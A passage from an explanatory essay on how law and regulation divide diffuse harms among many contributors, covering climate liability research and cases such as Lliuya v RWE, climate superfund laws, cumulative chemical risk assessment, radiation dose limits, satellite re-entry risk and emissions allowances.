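Liability could lead a firm to spend its safety budget on the lesser danger. Suppose a firm runs a 1% risk of an accident costing £10 billion and a separate 1% risk of human extinction. Its expected damages are £100 million, all from the accident. Halving the risk of the accident would save the firm £50 million, while halving the risk of extinction would save it nothing, because nobody would be left to sue. To make the firm account for the risk of extinction, the law would have to act beforehand, by forbidding the conduct, charging for it in advance or,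 as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed, adding punitive damages when a smaller accident occurs.

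## How is climate damage divided among emitters?

Climate change is the largest harm that anyone has asked a court to divide. Many people are able to sue over it, and the biggest contributors are well known. But greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide from a German power station warms Peru as much as a tonne emitted in Peru, and nobody can tell which tonne melted a particular glacier. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate suits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to damages.

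### From an oil well to a lost income

Someone seeking climate damages from a particular company has to show how much it emitted, how much those emissions warmed the planet, and how much that warming cost the claimant. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates all three for 111 fossil fuel companies. Its emissions figures come from the Carbon Majors database, which multiplies each company's coal, oil and gas production by standard emission factors.

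Callahan and Mankin simulated the past climate about 1,000 times with a simple model, varying its settings to allow for uncertainty. They then removed one company's carbon dioxide and methane emissions and ran the model again. Without Chevron's emissions, the world in 2020 would have been about 0.025°C cooler. They used more detailed climate models to convert each global temperature difference into regional ones, and looked at the five hottest days of the year in each region. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036°C hotter on average between 1991 and 2020.

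The last step was a formula, estimated from economic data, that links very hot days to growth. An extra degree on the five hottest days cuts growth by more than one percentage point in tropical regions and by much less in temperate ones. Tropical economies recover within two or three years.

company's contribution = losses in the actual world − losses in the same world without its emissions

By this method, heat caused by the 111 companies cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Three of the largest contributors were:

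| Company | Emissions, 1920–2020 (billion tonnes of carbon) | Heat losses, 1991–2020 ($ trillion) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 16.6 | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Chevron | 14.2 | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 13.2 | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |

These are marginal shares, but unlike those of the reckless AI developers, they nearly add up to the total. Investor-owned companies as a group account for about $14 trillion of the full $28 trillion, and state-owned companies account for the other $14 trillion. The shares nearly add up because losses rise almost linearly with emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of all emissions since 1850. The Shapley value would therefore give much the same shares.

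A company's emissions alone are only a rough guide to the damage it caused. Saudi Aramco emitted about 26% more than ExxonMobil but did only 7% more damage, probably because more of its emissions came late in the period and had less time to do harm. The date from which a court starts counting affects the damage total even more. A company with 5% of global emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion of losses if the count starts in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990. Scientists can't settle the date, because it depends on when a company should have known that its emissions were harmful.

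Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to climate claims, but they make a stronger case for world totals than for particular losses. They put Chevron's contribution to the losses from the 2012 heatwave in the United States at $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the average is a loss of $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The Russian estimate might still satisfy the more-likely-than-not rule.

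Losses that occur only past a threshold are harder to divide among emitters. Income falls a little with each fraction of a degree of warming, but a flood either gets over a wall or it doesn't, and removing one company's emissions will rarely change the outcome. The study covers only extreme heat, and Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes that victims of Hurricane Helene's flooding in North Carolina could not easily use it.

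The model also keeps everything except the climate the same, including the oil trade. If Chevron had never existed, its rivals would probably have sold some of the same oil, so the world without Chevron would have been hotter than the model assumes. Those sales don't matter under the NESS test, which depends only on what people actually did, but a court that takes the but-for test literally might take them into account.

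In 2003 the physicist Myles Allen proposed an approach that avoids the but-for test. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, two thirds of the risk comes from warming, so emitters as a group should pay for two thirds of the damage. A company with 1% of emissions would then owe about 0.67% of the loss. This is proportionate liability for risk on a global scale. Callahan and Mankin expect courts to be reluctant to accept it.

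### Whose emissions are they?

Carbon accounting calls a company's own emissions scope 1, those from the energy it buys scope 2, and those of its suppliers and customers scope 3. The Carbon Majors figures combine scope 1 with the scope 3 emissions from burning the fuel each company sold. Burning the fuel accounts for most of the total, and for by far the larger part of an oil producer's share.

Oil companies can object that they didn't burn the fuel. Drivers chose to buy petrol and benefited from it, and the producers' bill would include the drivers' share of the harm. Callahan and Mankin answer that the companies predicted global warming decades ago while casting doubt on it in public. They compare the companies to a drug maker that fails to warn of side effects, and say the drug's benefits don't excuse that failure. The comparison is a good reason to charge producers something, but it doesn't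 show that they should pay in full for every tonne emitted.

Courts could also charge for the same tonne twice. Suppose a mining company digs up coal that releases a million tonnes of carbon dioxide when a power company burns it. If one court charges the mining company as the producer and another charges the power company as the emitter, together they pay for two million tonnes. Both companies are causes, so both could be liable, but their final shares have to add up to one million. A court could divide the million tonnes between them according to fault, as the English judges did with the bank and the hospital trust in *Webb*. The main argument for counting by producer is that it is much easier to sue 111 companies than several billion people who use fuel.

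### A house below a glacial lake

RWE, a German energy company, is a simpler defendant in this respect because it burns coal in its own power stations. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued it in 2015 with the support of the environmental group Germanwatch. He argued that RWE's emissions had helped melt the glaciers above Lake Palcacocha and so increased the risk that the lake would flood his home in Huaraz, an Andean city about 25 km away.

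Nothing had flooded yet, so Lliuya asked the court to declare that RWE must bear part of the cost of protecting his property, in proportion to the company's share of global emissions, according to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025). He first put that share at 0.47%. It had fallen to 0.38% by the time of the decision, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. If the protective works cost $4 million, RWE would owe $15,200, and Lliuya would have to win against about 263 companies with the same share of emissions to recover the whole cost.

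The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim against RWE in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, that nobody could separate those emissions from everyone else's, and that even a major emitter adds too little to matter. On that reasoning nobody is liable for climate change, because the same arguments apply to every emitter.

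The appeal court in Hamm disagreed and decided in November 2017 that the claim was legally coherent. It then spent years gathering evidence, including a site visit to Peru in May 2022 and a two-day hearing of experts in March 2025 (EAPIL, *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE*, 2025).

The outcome depended on the flood risk. The court's two experts put the probability that a flood wave would reach the house within 30 years at 1%, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Even then, the water would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would not damage the structure. Lliuya's own expert replied that warming permafrost was weakening the rock above the lake, which raised the probability to 10% or even 20%. On 28 May 2025 the court accepted its own experts' figures and dismissed the appeal.

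The standard resembles the one in *Fletcher v Bealey*, where the paper maker lost because he could not prove that the danger was imminent. Justice Ryan's more generous approach in *Wilsonville* would probably not have helped either, since 20 centimetres of water would hardly be catastrophic. Because the danger to the house was so small, the judges had no reason to ask what RWE had contributed to it. They never assessed the climate attribution science (Lexxion, *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025*, 2025).

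They nevertheless explained when an emitter could be liable. Section 1004 of the German Civil Code protects owners against interference with their property, and presiding judge Rolf Meyer said it might give someone in Lliuya's position a claim. If the danger were serious enough, a large emitter that refused to help prevent it could owe a share of the cost proportional to its emissions.

Germanwatch's *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) said that the court had made legal history, while RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) said that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) is right that the passage on liability does not bind other courts, because Lliuya would have lost without it. Still, it is an appeal court's detailed argument that a company with less than half a percent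 of the world's emissions can owe its share. According to Germanwatch, it also discusses when such companies could have foreseen the harm, which a later court would need to settle before choosing a starting date.

### Bills from Vermont and New York

A legislature can spare victims much of this proof by deciding itself who should pay. Vermont was the first to do so, in 2024, with a law modelled on CERCLA, the federal hazardous waste act. Witnesses submitted an early version of Callahan and Mankin's study on the bill that February. New York followed in December, and both laws are known as climate superfunds.

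The Vermont and New York laws apply to companies that extracted fossil fuels or refined crude oil and whose products account for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, counted from 1995 to 2024 in Vermont and from 2000 to 2024 in New York. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company reaches the threshold at roughly 2.3 billion barrels. Liability is strict, so neither state has to prove that a company lied. Both laws exclude companies with too little connection to the state for the US Constitution to allow the charge.

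Vermont did not fix a total. Its treasurer has to estimate what the emissions have cost the state, and each company then owes a part of that cost based on its emissions. New York set the total in advance, at $75 billion over 25 years, or about $3 billion a year, as Jones (2026), in *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*, reports. The state would divide it like this:

company's bill = $75 billion × its covered emissions ÷ the covered emissions of all the liable companies

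A company responsible for 3 billion tonnes out of a combined 300 billion would therefore owe 1%, or $750 million.

In *Brown*, California's highest court refused to scale up market shares in this way. Under New York's formula, if a large foreign producer is beyond the state's reach, the others pay its part. Whether they pay too much depends on what climate change costs New York. Suppose the liable companies produced 40% of global emissions. If the state's costs are $200 billion, their part is $80 billion and the $75 billion charge is slightly low. If the costs are only $100 billion, their part is $40 billion and the charge is almost twice that.

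New York has so far collected nothing under its climate superfund law. On 31 August 2026, a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, struck down the law because federal law overrides it (preemption). She sided with 22 Republican state attorneys general and industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New York cannot enforce law demanding companies pay climate change superfund*. On 23 September, a second judge, P. Kevin Castel, ruled for the federal government in a separate case. He held that the law conflicted with the Clean Air Act and intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs (Jones 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). He permanently barred New York from enforcing it, nearly two years before companies were due to receive their payment notices.

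Both rulings objected to a state charging for emissions far beyond its borders, not to the arithmetic. Any formula based on global emissions has to charge for such emissions. Vermont's law has drawn similar suits from industry groups and the federal government. *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case* (Brown, 2026) suggests that the first New York decision could make other states hesitate, but *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) cautions that the fight may not be over.

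### Boulder at the Supreme Court

Much now depends on a Colorado case that the city and county of Boulder brought against ExxonMobil and Suncor in April 2018 over the rising cost of heatwaves, wildfires, droughts and floods. The city and county allege that the companies sold fossil fuels while concealing the dangers. Their claims include nuisance, trespass, consumer protection violations and civil conspiracy, according to Legal Planet's *Guide to Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. In May 2025 Colorado's highest court ruled 5–2 that federal law did not block the case.

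The conspiracy claim could affect how a court divides the loss. Colorado normally limits each defendant to its own share of the fault, but makes people who consciously conspire to commit a wrong jointly liable. Other claimants have asked for joint liability outright. Callahan and Mankin quote a complaint in which Puerto Rican towns blame oil companies "jointly and severally" for the 2017 hurricanes.

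The US Supreme Court must first decide whether Boulder can sue. The main issue in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) is whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of interstate and international emissions. The Court also asked whether it may hear the case yet, since it can normally review only final judgments and Boulder's case has not reached trial. The federal government argues that the Colorado decision counts as final because it came from a self-contained proceeding, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies Appeal* (2026).

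At the hearing on 5 October 2026, the companies' lawyer warned that some 90,000 municipalities could end up making energy policy through juries. Justice Kavanaugh seemed to agree that pollution crossing state lines is a federal matter and spoke of a "wall of precedents" (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). Justice Kagan compared the case to suits against tobacco and opioid companies. Boulder's lawyer insisted that the case was about deception, not emissions. That distinction is useful legally but makes causation harder to prove. The city would have to show how much fuel people burned because the companies misled them, which the Carbon Majors figures do not measure.

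Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA who writes for Legal Planet, argues that awarding damages is not a form of regulation. He points to *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages against a nuclear company even though federal law closely regulated nuclear safety. He also warns that a broad win for the oil companies might help other defendants argue that state courts cannot deal with any widespread harm that crosses borders.

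Justice Alito is not taking part, so a 4–4 tie is possible. A tie would let Boulder's case continue in Colorado, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). In *Climate Change and State Authority*, Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027.

### Orders to cut emissions

Dutch courts have gone further when claimants asked for lower emissions instead of money. In 2015 the Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, persuaded a court in The Hague to order the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government objected that the country produced only about 0.5% of the world's emissions, so its cuts would make hardly any difference.

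The Dutch Supreme Court rejected that argument in December 2019. It held that each country is responsible for its own part, even if that part is small or other countries fail to do theirs. It reasoned that no cut is too small to matter, because the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous, and every tonne saved leaves more of that amount available. This is close to Parfit's view that an imperceptible contribution can still be wrong.

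The 25% came from an estimate by climate scientists that developed countries as a group needed to cut emissions by 25% to 40%. The court took the bottom of that range.

Another Dutch group, Milieudefensie, sued Shell, but no such figure existed for an oil company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its net emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The judges agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but they found too little scientific agreement on how much any one company must cut. The 45% figure is a global average, and the right figure for one company may be different. For example, if a company sells more gas to customers who then give up coal, its own emissions may rise while the world's fall.

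The appeal court also doubted that an order about customers' emissions would work. Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, but a competitor would then take over the trade. The same substitution problem complicates Callahan and Mankin's model. One attraction of emissions trading is that a limit on the whole market could solve this problem, which an order against one seller can't. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

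In an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, unanimously concluded that states must take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. Such opinions are influential but not binding. A state that fails in this duty may owe compensation to those it injures. It can't defend itself by arguing that many other states contributed, because an injured state can pursue each responsible state separately, and scientists can work out how much each has emitted.

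The judges gave no formula for dividing the damages. A state claiming compensation has to show that its loss has a sufficiently direct and certain link to another state's breach. A state commits a breach by failing to take care, not simply by emitting. Two states with equal emissions could therefore owe very different sums if only one had made a serious effort to reduce them.

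## How do regulators add up many small risks?

Courts usually have to work out one emitter's share of a harm that has already begun. Regulators can limit each source before it does any damage, but a limit on each source doesn't limit the total. Suppose the law allows every factory on a river to release up to one kilogram of mercury a year. Ten factories can release ten kilograms between them, and if thirty more open, the total can rise to forty kilograms without anyone breaking the rule.

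The gap matters most for poisons that do little harm below a certain dose. Several sources can each stay below that dose and still exceed it together, like the two factories that killed the fish. Chemical regulators try to close the gap by adding up people's exposures. Radiation regulators first limit the total dose, then allow each source only part of it.

### Pesticides that act the same way

A tolerance is the largest amount of a pesticide that US law allows to remain on a food. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to assess each pesticide separately when setting tolerances. A child could therefore eat traces of ten similar pesticides that the agency had judged safe only individually.

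In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider the combined effects of substances with "a common mechanism of toxicity". EPA had until 2006 to review every limit on pesticide residue in food that was in force when the act passed, starting with the pesticides that seemed to pose the greatest risk.

EPA treats pesticides as having a common mechanism if they cause the same toxic effect in the same organ through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events. Under this narrow test, the agency doesn't have to add together the risks of two pesticides that damage the nerves in different ways, even though a child who eats both may be worse off. The justification is that when two chemicals act in the same way, one behaves like a diluted version of the other, so their doses can be added. If they act differently, the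 sum could overstate or understate the risk.

### The hazard index

Cumulative risk assessment is a regulator's estimate of the combined risk from several sources or substances. One of the simplest methods is the hazard index. It relies on reference doses, which are estimates of how much of a chemical a person could take in every day for life without an appreciable risk of harm. The regulator divides the exposure to each chemical by its reference dose and adds up the results:

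hazard index = (exposure₁ ÷ reference dose₁) + (exposure₂ ÷ reference dose₂) + …

Suppose three chemicals damage the liver in the same way, and someone takes in a little of each. The doses below are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day:

| Chemical | Exposure | Reference dose | Exposure ÷ reference dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
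| Hazard index | | | 1.2 |

A regulator who checked the chemicals separately would pass all three, since no exposure is more than half of its reference dose. But the three fractions add up to a hazard index of 1.2, and an index above 1 is a reason for concern. Reference doses include a safety margin, so 1.2 means that the margin is smaller than the regulator intended, not that 20% of people will fall ill.

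A drawback is that safety margins differ. A regulator may set a low reference dose because a chemical is very toxic or because nobody has studied it much, and the hazard index treats the two cases alike. Relative potency factors largely avoid this problem. The regulator picks one well-studied substance, the index chemical, and compares the doses that produce the same effect:

relative potency factor = effective dose of the index chemical ÷ effective dose of the other chemical

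If it takes ten times as much of a pesticide as of the index chemical to produce the effect, the pesticide's factor is 0.1, and ten micrograms of it count as one microgram of the index chemical. The regulator can then add up all the doses as if they were doses of a single substance. This works best if the factor stays about the same at high and low doses, which isn't always true.

### The organophosphate assessment

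In 1999 EPA identified organophosphates as the first group of pesticides with a common mechanism. They block an enzyme that switches off nerve signals, so the signals continue and overstimulate nerves throughout the body. The agency released a preliminary assessment of the group in December 2001, a revised one in June 2002 and an update in August 2006, according to its *Common Mechanism Groups; Cumulative Exposure and Risk Assessment*.

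The agency chose methamidophos as the index chemical and compared the other pesticides with it by their effect on the enzyme in rats' brains. It could then combine what people took in from food, drinking water and products used around the home.

EPA pictures the total as a "risk cup" that all these uses share. According to *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, a guide from the farm safety database NASD, EPA believed that about 80% of a typical American's pesticide intake came from food and the rest from drinking water and household exposure. If the cup is too full, food tolerances have to come down. A pesticide sprayed on lawns can therefore use up room that farmers need for one sprayed on apples. The group as a whole has to meet the Act's standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", as EPA's *Assessing Cumulative Risk* explains.

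EPA concluded in 2006 that the organophosphates met this standard. By then, manufacturers had withdrawn many uses under pressure from EPA, including most household uses of two common insecticides, chlorpyrifos and diazinon. EPA had negotiated these cuts one pesticide at a time, and they did much to bring the group within the standard.

### Guidance and practice since 2025

EPA has wanted to apply the idea more widely since 1997, when its head told every office to consider cumulative risk in planning major assessments. Its *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (January 2025) extend well beyond pesticides and include conditions such as poor nutrition or limited access to health care, which can make the same dose of a chemical more harmful. But the guidelines are not binding, and they let assessors choose how to calculate the risk.

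The agency was also working on a broader framework for cumulative impacts and accepted public comments on it until February 2025. In March 2025 it abolished an advisory council that had urged it to expand this work, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

The most important recent assessment deals with phthalates, chemicals that make plastics more flexible. Some reduce testosterone in unborn male rats and can cause reproductive defects. EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis* (2025) covers six phthalates that have this effect. The agency left out a seventh, DIDP, which can damage the liver but doesn't disrupt male development in this way.

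The index chemical is dibutyl phthalate, or DBP. It takes 149 milligrams of DBP per kilogram of body weight per day to reduce testosterone in the unborn rats by 40%, and 178 milligrams of a related chemical, DEHP. The relative potency factor for DEHP is therefore 149/178, or 0.84.

EPA took 2,100 micrograms of DBP per kilogram per day as its starting point for human risk and divided it by 30 to allow for uncertainty. The cup is therefore full at 70 micrograms. To find out how full it is, the agency used urine tests from a national health survey in 2017 and 2018. The highest figures were for boys aged three to five with heavy exposure, meaning the 95th percentile for each chemical:

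| Phthalate | Daily intake | Relative potency factor | Intake as DBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBP | 2.02 | 1 | 2.02 |
| DEHP | 6.44 | 0.84 | 5.41 |
| BBP | 2.46 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| DIBP | 2.12 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| DINP | 4.80 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Total | | | 10.8 |

Intakes are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The boys took in more DINP than any other listed phthalate except DEHP, but it adds the least to the total because it is so weak. The sixth phthalate, DCHP, is missing because the survey had stopped testing for it after rarely finding any.

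The total fills 15.5% of the cup. This probably overstates the exposure of a boy at the 95th percentile overall, because a boy who takes in an unusually large amount of one phthalate may not take in as much of the other four. On the other hand, the total leaves out ten phthalates that a Canadian assessment included in 2020. The American survey has no urine tests from infants and toddlers, and EPA's scientific advisers warned that its sample of about 5,000 people a year cannot represent people with unusually high exposure, such as factory workers.

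For workers, the agency adds this everyday exposure to what they take in on the job, which can change the result. Suppose a woman takes in the equivalent of 68 micrograms of DBP per kilogram at work, just under the level that fills the cup. If her everyday exposure is at the 95th percentile for women of reproductive age, it adds 3.55 micrograms and brings the total to 71.55, which is over that level. EPA still doesn't have to find the risk unreasonable, because it can consider other factors.

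The agency finished evaluating five of the phthalates on December 31, 2025, and announced the evaluations in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. It found unreasonable risks to workers, mainly from breathing in phthalates during spraying and manufacturing. According to EPA's *Phthalates*, four of the five also endanger aquatic life, but the agency found no unreasonable risk to consumers from the uses it evaluated. The planned regulations therefore cover workplaces and the environment (Borst, 2026, *EPA to boost worker — not consumer — protections for phthalates*).

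The Toxic Substances Control Act, which governs these evaluations, requires EPA to decide on each chemical separately. It also gives EPA no power over phthalates in food, cosmetics or medical devices, which other regulators oversee. The urine tests measure phthalates from all of these sources. If phthalates in food alone brought people to the limit of acceptable exposure, EPA could restrict paints and adhesives under this law but not the food.

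### Dividing a radiation limit in advance

Radiation protection starts with a limit on a person's total dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose recommendations most countries broadly follow, recommends a public limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from all regulated sources combined. The limit excludes medical treatment and natural background radiation, which averages 2 to 3 mSv a year worldwide.

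Doses in sieverts are easy to add because the unit works rather like a relative potency factor. It weights each type of radiation by the harm it does, so a given amount of energy from alpha particles counts twenty times as much as the same amount from X-rays. Regulators also generally assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small, which would mean that a given dose adds the same risk whatever its source.

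Each source then gets a lower ceiling, called a dose constraint, to leave room for the others. The Commission has recommended a constraint of no more than about 0.3 mSv a year for the disposal of radioactive waste, and Britain applies the same figure to new sources of radioactive discharges. Someone who lived near three such sources would receive at most:

3 × 0.3 = 0.9 mSv a year

That leaves 0.1 mSv for smaller or more distant sources. With five sources at 0.3 mSv, the same person could receive 1.5 mSv, which is over the limit. The constraint therefore depends on how many sources regulators expect to affect the same people, and they have to lower it if that number grows. In practice, doses are usually below the constraint, because operators must also keep them as low as is reasonably achievable.

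The United States divides the total less consistently. Its nuclear regulator applies the 1 mSv limit to each licensed operation separately, which alone would leave the same gap as the mercury rule. But a stricter limit of 0.25 mSv applies to the combined dose from most of the civilian nuclear fuel cycle.

### Falling satellites

The rules for satellites that fall back to Earth set no comparable limit on total risk. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that the re-entry of a spacecraft or rocket stage should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone on the ground. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, applies that figure to each satellite. This made sense when there were few satellites, but companies now launch them in constellations of thousands and replace them every few years.

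Congress asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, to look into the danger. The FAA's *Report to Congress on the Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) relies on calculations by the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation. They assume that twelve planned constellations would be complete by 2035, with 54,902 satellites in orbit and about 9,800 re-entering each year. If every satellite only just met the limit, the expected number of casualties would be:

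9,800 × 1/10,000 = 0.98 a year

The estimate was about 0.6 casualties a year, compared with 0.07 from all re-entries in 2021. That works out to a risk of about 6 in 100,000 for the average satellite, which is within its limit. The FAA also mistakenly put the chance of a death on the ground in 2035 at 61%. An average of 0.61 casualties a year means about a 46% chance of at least one, because some years would have several. A casualty may also be an injury rather than a death. The risk to any one person would still be tiny, since in 2021 it was less than one in 13 billion.

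More than 85% of the estimated risk in 2035 came from SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The Aerospace Corporation assumed that each satellite could leave three dangerous fragments. SpaceX had told the FCC in 2021 that its satellites burn up completely and pose "zero Risk of Human Casualty", and the FCC accepted this. SpaceX objected to the FAA's estimate, and the Aerospace Corporation replied that it was reviewing the data, according to AccuWeather.

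If SpaceX is right, the estimate for 2035 falls to about 0.09 casualties a year, not much more than in 2021. The Aerospace Corporation's *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards* separately put the risk from large constellations at up to one casualty every ten years, so the FAA's figure deserves some caution. But SpaceX's reply covers only its own satellites. If 10,000 satellites from other companies re-entered every year and each just met the limit, the rule would allow an average of one casualty a year.

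Operators could avoid most of the danger by steering their satellites into an empty stretch of ocean. The FAA considers this the best remedy, but the limit of 1 in 10,000 gives the owner of a small satellite little reason to pay for it.

### Who has to cut back?

The main criticism of adding up risks is that the sum doesn't determine who must reduce them. EPA warns its staff not to confuse an assessment with a decision about what to do. In the three-chemical example, the hazard index falls from 1.2 to 1 if people's exposure to A falls by half, to B by 40% or to C by two thirds, or if exposure to all three falls by a sixth. Each manufacturer can truthfully say that its own product is within its limit, and argue that the others should cut back.

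The satellite regulators ran into the same difficulty. When the FCC asked whether to limit the total risk from a constellation, companies that operated or might operate large ones preferred a limit for each satellite, while the other commenters preferred a cumulative limit. The FAA questioned how a yearly risk budget could be divided. The first applicants might use it all, but giving every applicant an equal share would require them all to apply at the start of the year. It was also unclear whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it re-enters, which is hard to predict. The FAA's budget also wouldn't cover satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad. A shared risk budget for AI developers would raise similar questions.

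For local pollution, some states put most of the burden on new facilities. New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law of 2020 covers eight types of facility, including incinerators, landfills and major sources of air pollution. It protects "overburdened" communities, which it identifies by their shares of low-income households, minority residents and households with limited English. A company that wants to build a covered facility in one of these communities must assess the pollution and other stresses that residents already face, along with those the facility would add. If the community would end up worse off than others, the state must refuse the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest there. For an existing facility, the state can attach conditions to an expansion or a renewed permit but can't use the law to refuse either.

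A similar law in New York bars new projects that would add more than a trivial amount of pollution to a community that already bears a disproportionate burden.

These laws are easier to apply than a formula because the state doesn't have to calculate every polluter's share. They also stop a company from arguing that its contribution is too small to matter when the neighbourhood already has too much pollution. But they favour existing polluters, since an old incinerator can keep running while the state refuses a permit to a cleaner plant. Traffic, often a large part of the problem, needs no such permit. Refusing new permits slows the rise in total pollution, but only the conditions on existing facilities can reduce it.

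## How does a total limit become individual allowances?

A cap is a legal limit on the total amount that all sources may release. Regulators turn it into an allowance for each source, which is that source's own limit, and the allowances determine who has to cut back.

Suppose forty factories together release forty kilograms of mercury a year into a river. The regulator first chooses a lower total, say ten kilograms, based on how much mercury the fish can tolerate. It also needs a unit that inspectors can measure and that corresponds to the harm. Kilograms of mercury meet both requirements fairly well. Proposals for permits to use computing power in AI training rely on the assumption that computing power is a good guide to danger. The regulator then divides the ten kilograms among the factories, monitors their discharges and penalises any factory that exceeds its allowance. The penalty has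 to cost more than complying, since a factory that would have to spend $50,000 to avoid releasing a kilogram will prefer a $20,000 fine. The regulator can later lower the total if cleaner equipment becomes available or the original total proves too high.

### Who gets the allowances?

Dividing the total is usually the most contested step, because allowances are worth money. Suppose two steel mills make the same amount of steel. The old mill emits 80 tonnes of a pollutant a year and the modern mill emits 40, and the regulator wants to reduce the total from 120 tonnes to 90. The old mill can cut up to 30 tonnes at $10 a tonne. Any other cut, at either mill, costs $30 a tonne.

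It is cheapest for the old mill to make all the cuts, at a cost of $300. A regulator who doesn't know this might order each mill to cut by a quarter, which would cost $500. If the mills can trade allowances, the regulator doesn't need to know their costs, because the modern mill will pay the old one to cut on its behalf. However the regulator divides the 90 allowances, the old mill ends up emitting 50 tonnes and the modern one 40. But the division determines who pays. If an allowance sells for $20, the results are:

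| Method | Old mill's allowances | Modern mill's allowances | Old mill gains | Modern mill gains | Government gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 60 | 30 | $200 | −$200 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 45 | 45 | −$100 | $100 | 0 |
| Auction | none free | none free | −$1,000 | −$800 | $1,800 |
| Regulator's order, no trading | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gains exclude the $300 the old mill spends on cuts. The last row applies only if the regulator knows enough to order the cheapest cuts.

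Allocation by past emissions favours the firms that polluted most. That makes established companies more likely to accept a cap, but newcomers receive nothing unless the regulator keeps a reserve for them. It also discourages firms that expect a cap from cutting emissions early, because lower past emissions mean fewer allowances. A benchmark gives every firm the same allowance per tonne of product, which favours cleaner producers but is hard to apply when products differ. An auction raises money for the public and spares the regulator from judging claims for free allowances. Firms that compete with foreign producers object to auctions most, because their rivals may not face the same cost.

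### A pollution budget for a lake

US water law relies mainly on the regulator's order. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, states must list the waters that are too polluted for uses such as swimming or fishing. For each pollutant responsible, they then set a total maximum daily load:

total maximum daily load = allocations to point sources + allocations to diffuse sources + margin of safety

A point source, such as a sewage works, discharges through a pipe or channel. Diffuse pollution washes off farms, streets and forests when it rains. The margin of safety allows for what scientists don't know about how the water will respond. Some states also hold back part of the total for future growth, much as radiation constraints leave room for new sources.

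Suppose a lake can absorb 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year. The state keeps 100 kilograms as a margin of safety and allocates 300 to sewage works and 600 to runoff. If the sewage works now release 500 kilograms and runoff carries 900, the sewage works have to cut their discharges by 40% and runoff has to fall by a third.

The largest of these budgets covers Chesapeake Bay, which receives water from six states and the District of Columbia. In 2010 EPA limited the nitrogen reaching the bay to 185.9 million pounds a year, a cut of about 25%. Farm groups sued, arguing that the Act let the agency set a total but not divide it among types of source. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected this argument, partly because the word "total" suggests a sum of several parts.

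Enforcing the individual allocations is harder. A sewage works needs a federal permit, so its allocation becomes a binding condition of that permit. Most farms need no such permit, and states rely largely on subsidies and persuasion to reduce farm runoff. In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office (2013), state officials reported that 83% of the pollution budgets had met their targets for point sources, such as sewage works, but only 20% had met those for diffuse sources, such as farms.

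### Charging every polluter for the total

It is difficult to penalise a farm for exceeding its allowance when nobody can measure its runoff. The economist Kathleen Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed an ambient charge, which depends on the pollution in the lake instead of on each farm's discharge:

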